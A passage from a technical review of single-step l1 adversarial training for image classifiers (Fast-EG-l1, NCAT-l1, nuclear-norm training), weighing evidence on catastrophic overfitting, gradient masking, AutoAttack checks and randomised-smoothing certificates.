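| N-FGSM | 44.21 | 35.79 | 30.28 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 23.53 |
| GradAlign | 36.38 | 33.19 | – | 1.52 | 1.52 | – |
| FGSM-RS | 36.29 | 33.23 | 36.64 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 22.12 |
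| AdaAT | 31.84 | 28.64 | 28.62 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 26.96 |

Fast-EG-l1 has the best robust accuracy of the fast methods on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, it trains almost four times as fast as l1-APGD, but its robust accuracy is 5.5 points lower. Its 50% robust accuracy is about what Croce and Hein got with ten steps of the less sparse version of SLIDE.

It beats nuclear-norm training by only 0.9 to 1.9 points, but takes about a third less time on the two CIFAR datasets and a quarter less on ImageNet-100. Remedies designed for l-infinity training do not reliably work for l1 training. GradAlign doubles the training time of FGSM-RS for almost no gain. N-FGSM beats FGSM-RS by about eight points on CIFAR-10 but loses to it by six on ImageNet-100.

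No published comparison tests Fast-EG-l1 and NCAT-l1 under the same conditions. NCAT-l1 scored 55.9% and Fast-EG-l1 scored 50.27%, but part of that gap may come from differences in setup, because l1-APGD training also scored higher in the comparison by Sriramanan and colleagues (59.5%) than in the one by Jiang, Liu and colleagues (55.77%). NCAT-l1 is 3.6 points behind l1-APGD in its comparison, and Fast-EG-l1 is 5.5 points behind in its own. That slightly favours NCAT-l1, though NCAT-l1 probably needs more computing time. Its curriculum adds no computing time per epoch, so an epoch should take about as long as with NuAT, which is 1.5 times as long as with Fast-EG-l1.

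Like NCAT-l1, Fast-EG-l1 seems to produce unusual robustness to l-infinity attacks. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested an l1-trained model by Jiang, Liu and colleagues and measured 35.5% accuracy under l-infinity attacks and 62.2% under l2 attacks. They did not name the training method, but the model's l1 accuracy of 52.0% on 1,000 images is within sampling error of Fast-EG-l1's result and further from l1-APGD's. If the model was trained with Fast-EG-l1, the dense training perturbations could explain its l-infinity robustness. They change about a quarter of the values by an average of eight grey levels, the usual l-infinity budget.

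### Why the larger training budget matters

Jiang, Liu and colleagues describe Fast-EG-l1 as having no extra hyperparameters to tune, and they support this by using the same rules for the step length and training budget on all three datasets. But their CIFAR-10 results show that the factor of two in the training budget is essential. The test budget is 12 in every row, and accuracies are in per cent.

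| Training budget | Clean | l1 robust |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 69.70 | 38.15 |
| 18 | 78.35 | 48.85 |
| 24 | 76.14 | 50.27 |
| 30 | 72.77 | 49.63 |
| 36 | 70.05 | 48.10 |

From 18 upwards, training on larger perturbations lowers clean accuracy, as usual, while robust accuracy changes by only about two points. The method is therefore not sensitive to the exact factor, as long as it is well above one.

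The first row breaks this pattern. Weaker training perturbations should give higher clean accuracy, but clean accuracy drops by almost nine points when the training budget falls from 18 to 12. The row looks much more like the early-stopped FGSM model of Sriramanan and colleagues, which had 71.8% clean and 32.5% robust accuracy. Most likely, training at a budget of 12 collapsed or became unstable, and the reported figures come from a checkpoint saved before this happened.

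If so, dense steps alone did not prevent the collapse. Under the same assumption about the gradient entries, a training budget of 12 would still change about 435 values, 14 times as many as a default SLIDE step. The rest of the stability would have come from the larger budget.

This is the opposite of l-infinity training, where larger budgets make FGSM more likely to collapse. One possible reason is that an l1 budget limits how many values a perturbation can usefully change, so a larger budget lets the attack change more values as well as increasing the perturbation's norm. An l-infinity step already changes every value, so a larger budget only increases its norm.

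### Does nuclear-norm training collapse without the curriculum?

The two papers seem to disagree about nuclear-norm training without a curriculum. For the same dataset and budget, Sriramanan and colleagues report a final robust accuracy of 1.2%, while Jiang, Liu and colleagues report 48.35%.

Checkpoint selection probably explains part of the difference. The 1.2% comes from the end of a 100-epoch run. If Jiang, Liu and colleagues reported the most robust checkpoint of each run, a later collapse would not appear in their table. Their FGSM-RS result is consistent with this, since the 36.29% they report is close to the 32.5% that Sriramanan and colleagues got by stopping early and far from the 0.0% at the end of training.

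But in the experiments of Sriramanan and colleagues, early stopping raised the robust accuracy of nuclear-norm training to only 36.1%, 12 points below 48.35%. The training schedule could explain much of this gap. Robust accuracy usually improves a lot late in training, as the learning rate falls. A run that collapses around epoch 50 of 100 misses this improvement, so even its best checkpoint is poor. The best checkpoint can be much better if the run collapses near the end, or finishes before it would have collapsed.

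The reported training times are compatible with a shorter schedule. Croce and Hein's ten-step l1-APGD training took 195 seconds per epoch on a ResNet-18. At that speed, the 2.58 hours that Jiang, Liu and colleagues report would allow about 48 epochs. This is only weak evidence, because different hardware could change the estimate considerably.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues may also have used a different penalty weight from the $\lambda=5$ that Sriramanan and colleagues used for NCAT-l1. The form of the l1 step may differ too, because a method designed for l-infinity attacks does not specify how to adapt its step to l1.

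Luck is a less likely explanation, because Jiang, Liu and colleagues report usable accuracy for nuclear-norm training on three datasets. Sriramanan and colleagues saw collapses in almost every run, so luck could explain one good result more easily than three.

The two results are therefore compatible. Nuclear-norm training can produce a fairly robust l1 model without a curriculum, but it needs a well-chosen schedule or checkpoint, and choosing the checkpoint requires testing with a stronger attack during training. NCAT-l1 did not need this careful selection in its five runs. To find out whether the model of Jiang, Liu and colleagues collapses later or not at all, one could train both versions for 100 epochs with their settings and plot accuracy under l1-APGD throughout.

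### One-step training after 2023

Newer one-step methods mostly target other norms. In 2025, Zhong and colleagues, who include one of Fast-EG-l1's designers, studied l0 attacks. They found that training against several budgets at once, a technique related to Fast-EG-l1's use of a larger budget, only partly corrects a one-step l0 attack's poor choice of locations.

For l-infinity, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* tested a method similar to nuclear-norm training. It penalises the squared difference between the model's outputs on the attacked image and on its noisy starting point. On CIFAR-100, one of three runs still collapsed, so penalising output changes does not guarantee stability in l-infinity training either.

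Models trained only against l1 attacks remain rare. Scionis and colleagues compared 20 CIFAR-10 defences in 2026, and only one, by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, was trained this way. It ranked first for l1 robustness over the full range of perturbation budgets, with a score of 81.9 out of 100. A model trained against l2 attacks came second with 64.1.

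## Does single-step training remove the masking or only hide it?

Single-step training can produce a model without gradient masking, where gradients steer attacks away from adversarial examples, yet still fall back into masking if someone trains for longer or changes the settings. NCAT-l1, the single-step method with the most published checks, probably produces models without heavy masking, although the checks could have missed a gap of several points between measured and true robustness. There is much less evidence that masking would not return with longer training or different settings.

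### The case for removal

Croce and Hein's SLIDE-trained model lost nearly all its accuracy under l1-APGD, but NCAT-l1 keeps 55.9% accuracy under l1-AutoAttack without having trained on l1-APGD. Its training attack takes a single step from random noise and usually maximises a different objective, so learning to defeat that step would help little against the test's 1,000 iterations of l1-APGD. In this respect, the result is more convincing than the 60% accuracy of Croce and Hein's best model, which was tested with nearly the same attack it had trained on.

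The changed objective also removes a shortcut in ordinary one-step training, where a model can lower its loss by learning to classify perturbed images better than clean ones, as happens in some FGSM collapses. NCAT-l1 penalizes any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed images, even if the perturbation made the prediction more accurate.

Robustness to unfamiliar attacks is further evidence. Sriramanan and colleagues tested their models on several kinds of altered image not used in training. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The corruptions are common image defects at their highest severity.

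| Training | Clean | Square, l1 | Square, l-infinity | Corruptions | Elastic distortion | Gabor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1-APGD, ten steps | 87.1 | 71.8 | 40.8 | 72.0 | 48.7 | 12.4 |
| NCAT-l1, one step | 81.7 | 65.2 | 48.5 | 67.0 | 54.1 | 12.9 |
| NCAT (l1 and l-infinity), one step | 80.3 | 60.1 | 53.8 | 65.0 | 71.4 | 14.9 |

NCAT-l1 does better than the ten-step model under the l-infinity Square attack and elastic distortion. It does worse on corrupted images, but the gap is about the same as on clean images.

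On ImageNet-100, Sriramanan and colleagues also used a perceptual attack, which limits how different the altered image looks rather than its distance in any norm. NCAT-l1 kept 26.6% accuracy, close to the 29.2% of a larger network trained on perceptual attacks, while a network trained against l-infinity attacks kept 1.5%. A model is unlikely to gain this robustness just by disabling a one-step l1 attack.

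These arguments apply less well to Fast-EG-l1, the other successful one-step method, because it trains on perturbed images with the usual loss. The argument that it removes the masking rather than hiding it depends instead on its denser steps and its accuracy under AutoAttack.

### The case for hiding

The same network can easily learn to make one-step l1 attacks fail. Random-start FGSM training and nuclear-norm training without the curriculum both ended with almost no robust accuracy. Weight settings that mask the gradients therefore exist, and NCAT-l1's loss could also be low with those settings. The curriculum changes the path training takes but does not eliminate those settings.

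Sriramanan and colleagues write in their supplement that training on the final threat model should last a "sufficiently short duration", meaning a few epochs; they used ten. They also had to choose the penalty weight, which ends at 5 for NCAT-l1. The multi-norm version uses 3 for its l1 attacks and 5 for its l-infinity attacks. They report no other weights for NCAT-l1, so it is unclear how close the working settings are to a collapse.

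A model can also be robust on some images and mask its gradients on others. Gomes examined two l-infinity defences that show this. Both kept 39% accuracy under AutoAttack, so they had probably gained some real robustness, but about three images in ten looked safe only because PGD failed to find an adversarial example. NCAT-l1's 55.9% could likewise reflect mostly real robustness and still be an overestimate.

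### What the published checks rule out

The first check for masking is the l1 Square Attack, a crude random search that left NCAT-l1 with 65.2% accuracy, compared with 55.9% under AutoAttack. This rules out masking so heavy that random search would break far more images than the AutoAttack result suggests. The Square Attack exposed such masking in the model by Xiao and colleagues.

For the second check, Sriramanan and colleagues attacked their models with l1-APGD at increasing budgets. Accuracy steadily fell to zero and the loss rose, which they took as evidence of a smooth loss surface. The result rules out two severe symptoms of masking: accuracy that stops falling as the budget grows, and an attack that fails even with an enormous budget.

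But accuracy can fall steadily to zero even when there is a lot of masking. One of Gomes's partly masked defences, Feature Scatter, kept 67.5% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8/255, 61.5% at 16/255 and 0% with no limit. Its accuracy also fell at each step, even though the 8/255 figure is at least 28.5 points too high.

Croce and Hein's figures suggest that the check is weak for l1-APGD in particular. When they raised the budget from 8 to 12, accuracy under their two l1-APGD attacks fell by 6.6 points on the heavily masked model by Xiao and colleagues, and by 8.8 to 19.6 points on the other 11 models. If heavy masking reduces the drop this little, the check would miss mild masking.

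The third check was an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Sriramanan and colleagues maximised the nuclear-norm objective they had used in training. They found it poorly suited to AutoAttack's search because it combines the outputs of a whole batch, which makes each perturbation less specific to its image. They then built an l1 version of GAMA-PGD, an attack that gradually reduces the weight of such a penalty. The multi-norm NCAT model kept 75.3% accuracy under this attack, five points below its clean accuracy, but 46.9% under AutoAttack's l1 attacks.

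The failure of a very weak attack shows little about how close a much stronger one comes to the worst case, so it does not support Sriramanan and colleagues' conclusion that AutoAttack is sufficient for a reliable estimate. The result also resembles masking, since the model resists an attack that uses its training objective but fails under one that uses a different objective. More likely, the attack's objective is badly suited to the task, because it rewards any large change in the outputs, including changes that leave the answer correct. Running the same attack on the model trained with l1-APGD would help to distinguish these explanations. If it failed there too, the problem would be the attack. Sriramanan and colleagues report the adaptive result only for the multi-norm model, so NCAT-l1 has no published adaptive test.

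The supplement does not plot the loss surface around individual images, but it does plot average curvature during training, which shows no sudden rise for NCAT. This rules out the sharp bends near the image that defeat one-step l-infinity attacks. However, an l1 attack may move a pixel from 0 to 1, and curvature near the original image is weak evidence about the loss surface that far away. The thresholds in Tramèr and Boneh's digit network are an extreme case, with low curvature but useless gradients.

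Gomes proposed some measures that could detect milder masking. One is the cosine similarity between the perturbations that FGSM and ten-step PGD find for the same image. At a budget of 8/255, it was 0.72 for a PGD-trained network and 0.07 for one that had collapsed in FGSM training. The two partly masked defences scored in between, at 0.45 and 0.48, as they should if the measure tracks the degree of masking. The other published defences scored between 0.65 and 0.77.

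An l1 version of the similarity measure could compare one-step perturbations with those of l1-APGD. Its scale would need recalibrating, because two sparse perturbations have a similarity of zero whenever they change different pixels, even if both are harmful. Gomes also warns that the values depend on the network architecture. A ResNet-18 trained with l1-APGD would be the natural baseline for NCAT-l1.

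### From AutoAttack to the absence of masking

The main paper on NCAT states that AutoAttack's white-box attacks, which have full access to the model, are "strictly stronger" than the other attacks Sriramanan and colleagues tried, "indicating the absence of gradient masking". The reasoning is that if the model's gradients were masked, attacks that don't use them should work better than attacks that do.

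l1-AutoAttack includes Square, so on the same images, accuracy under AutoAttack can never exceed accuracy under Square. Finding that it is lower therefore doesn't rule out masking, and the heavily masked model by Xiao and colleagues shows the same ordering. Comparing Square with the gradient attacks alone does expose the masking in that model, but Sriramanan and colleagues do not report separate results for these attacks on NCAT-l1.

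AutoAttack left NCAT-l1 with 9.3 points less accuracy than Square did, so gradient attacks must have succeeded where Square failed on roughly that share of images. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the difference was 3.3 points on the masked model and between 10.9 and 26.3 points on the other 11 models, so NCAT-l1 falls just below the normal range.

This is slightly less reassuring than the paper suggests, but probably not a warning sign. The two most robust models in that comparison had the smallest differences among the 11, at 10.9 and 11.5 points, presumably because there were fewer images left for any attack to break. The clean accuracies for NCAT-l1 also differ slightly between the two tests (81.7% and 81.1%), so Sriramanan and colleagues may have used different images or a different copy of the model. Either could account for a point or two.

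AutoAttack can also give a substantial score to a model with almost no robustness, so a good score does not prove that a model's gradients are unmasked. Croce and Hein describe the model by Xiao and colleagues as known to be non-robust, yet it kept 16.9% accuracy under the full set of attacks. If its true l1 robustness is near zero, masking inflated its score by up to 17 points, even with Square included. An error that large seems unlikely for NCAT-l1, whose results do not vary wildly between attacks as that model's do.

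The inference does establish that NCAT-l1 has no masking of the kind seen with SLIDE, where the training attack fails but l1-APGD breaks nearly every image. Robust accuracy could still be overstated by a smaller amount if the gradient attacks miss some images and Square, with only 5,000 queries, misses them too. Perturbations computed on another model would be a useful extra test because they do not depend on NCAT-l1's gradients. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues exposed the masking in their ImageNet network this way, but the NCAT paper and its supplement contain no such test.

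### Masking or just a weaker training attack?

NCAT-l1 is 3.6 points less robust than ten-step l1-APGD training on a ResNet-18, and Fast-EG-l1 trails by 5.5 points in its own comparison. These gaps reflect failures that AutoAttack found, so they are not evidence of gradient masking, which hides failures from attacks. The size of the gap therefore doesn't show whether, or how heavily, a finished model masks its gradients.

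A weaker training attack is enough to explain a loss of this size. If one step finds perturbations that are less harmful than those found in ten, the model trains less on the worst ones, and its true robustness is lower even without gradient masking. Croce and Hein gave the same explanation for the modest result of the less sparse version of SLIDE.

The two problems can still be connected during training, because slight masking would weaken the one-step attack and the model would learn less from the weaker attack. One way to separate them is to track the ratio that Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues used, the training attack's loss divided by a many-step attack's loss. If the ratio were low but steady from early in training, the attack would simply be weak, whereas if the ratio fell during training, the model would be learning to weaken the attack.

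The true gap may also be slightly smaller than 3.6 points, because training with l1-APGD seems to overfit slightly to that attack. NCAT-l1 did not train on it, so it should not have the same advantage.

One-step training does not always lose this much robustness. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained models with over twenty fast methods under the same conditions, using three random seeds for each method. Nuclear-norm training reached 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.5% for PGD training with the same weight averaging, and took well under half the time. The methods and accuracies are typical of l-infinity training, so the result does not carry over directly to l1. It still suggests that the drop in robustness under l1 comes from something particular to l1 attacks rather than from the nuclear-norm objective.

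### What a certificate could add

A certificate is a proof that no permitted perturbation changes a classifier's answer on a given image. The share of images classified correctly with a certificate is a lower bound on the classifier's true robustness, while attacks give an upper bound. If someone could prove 40% robustness for NCAT-l1, masking could account for at most 15.9 of its 55.9 points. Sriramanan and colleagues mention certificates as a possible guarantee against masking but leave them to future work.

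Randomised smoothing is a common way to get certificates for large networks. It turns a classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$, which adds random noise to the image many times and returns the answer that $f$ gives most often. For l1, the noise can be uniform between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ for each input value. Let $p$ be the probability that $f$ gives the most common answer. Moving the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy images, but the old and new clouds overlap by at least

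$$\prod_i\Big(1-\frac{|\delta_i|}{2\lambda}\Big)\;\ge\;1-\frac{\|\delta\|_1}{2\lambda}$$

whenever no value moves by more than $2\lambda$. The probability $p$ can therefore fall by at most $\|\delta\|_1/(2\lambda)$. The answer keeps its majority, and $g$ does not change its mind, as long as

$$\|\delta\|_1<2\lambda\Big(p-\frac12\Big).$$

This argument doesn't use gradients, so masking cannot inflate the result. In practice one has to estimate $p$ from samples, so the certificate holds at a chosen confidence level rather than with certainty.

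The certificate applies to $g$, the majority vote over noisy images. It does not rule out an adversarial example for the original network $f$, which is the model the 55.9% figure refers to.

The amount of noise is a second obstacle. With $p=0.9$, a budget of 12 requires $\lambda=15$, so each input value between 0 and 1 would receive noise of up to 15 in either direction. Only about one value in 30, or roughly 100 of the 3,072, would retain any information about the original image. NCAT-l1 was trained on nearly clean photographs, so its predictions on such noisy inputs would presumably be no better than chance. Noise of up to 0.25 would leave the photograph recognisable, but with the same $p$ it would certify an l1 distance of only 0.2, a sixtieth of the budget.

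Other forms of noise give somewhat different bounds. Training on noisy images would raise $p$, but it would produce a new network, whose certificate would not show whether the original network masks its gradients.

Some methods avoid the smoothed classifier by bounding the original network's behavior directly. Sriramanan and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Croce and Hein that adds a penalty during training to make a network provably robust in every norm from l1 to l-infinity. Such methods generally work because the network has been trained to suit the proof. For a deep network that wasn't trained this way, the bounds tend to be too loose to prove anything useful.

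### Repeated runs, longer runs and outside tests

The five NCAT-l1 runs, which used the same settings but different seeds, reached robust accuracies between 55.3% and 55.7%. This is good evidence that the published result was not luck, but five successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% at the 95% confidence level. Repeating the runs also cannot reveal a masking error that occurs in every run, because the same attacks would miss it each time.

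As of late 2026, there seems to be no independent re-evaluation of NCAT-l1, and no run longer than 100 epochs or with a CIFAR-10 training budget above 12. *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* has the closest outside test of the objective, in which nuclear-norm training without the curriculum produced a fairly robust model. This result supports the objective but not the schedule that makes NCAT-l1 stable.

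Fast-EG-l1 has had slightly more scrutiny. Its designers plotted robust accuracy for perturbation budgets from 3 to 24, using several step lengths. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues also tested what was probably a Fast-EG-l1 model. It did well, but their new attacks all use gradients, so the result is weak evidence against masking.

Recent work on other one-step methods is a good reason to run training for longer. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that limiting the size of a network's weights partly prevents the collapse, but that it may return at any point in training. Another remedy, an l2 penalty, failed late in training.

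Pan and Yao's results also include an apparent case of masking that a multi-step attack missed. ELLE, a one-step method that penalises departures from local linearity, averaged 47.2% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 32.5% under AutoAttack, with standard deviations over three runs of 8.8 and 25.3 points respectively. Those figures would fit two runs without masking, at about 47% under AutoAttack, and a third with about 37% under PGD but only 3% under AutoAttack. The penalty had therefore apparently failed to prevent masking in one of the three runs. Pan and Yao selected each model by its accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images, which did not exclude the apparently masked model.
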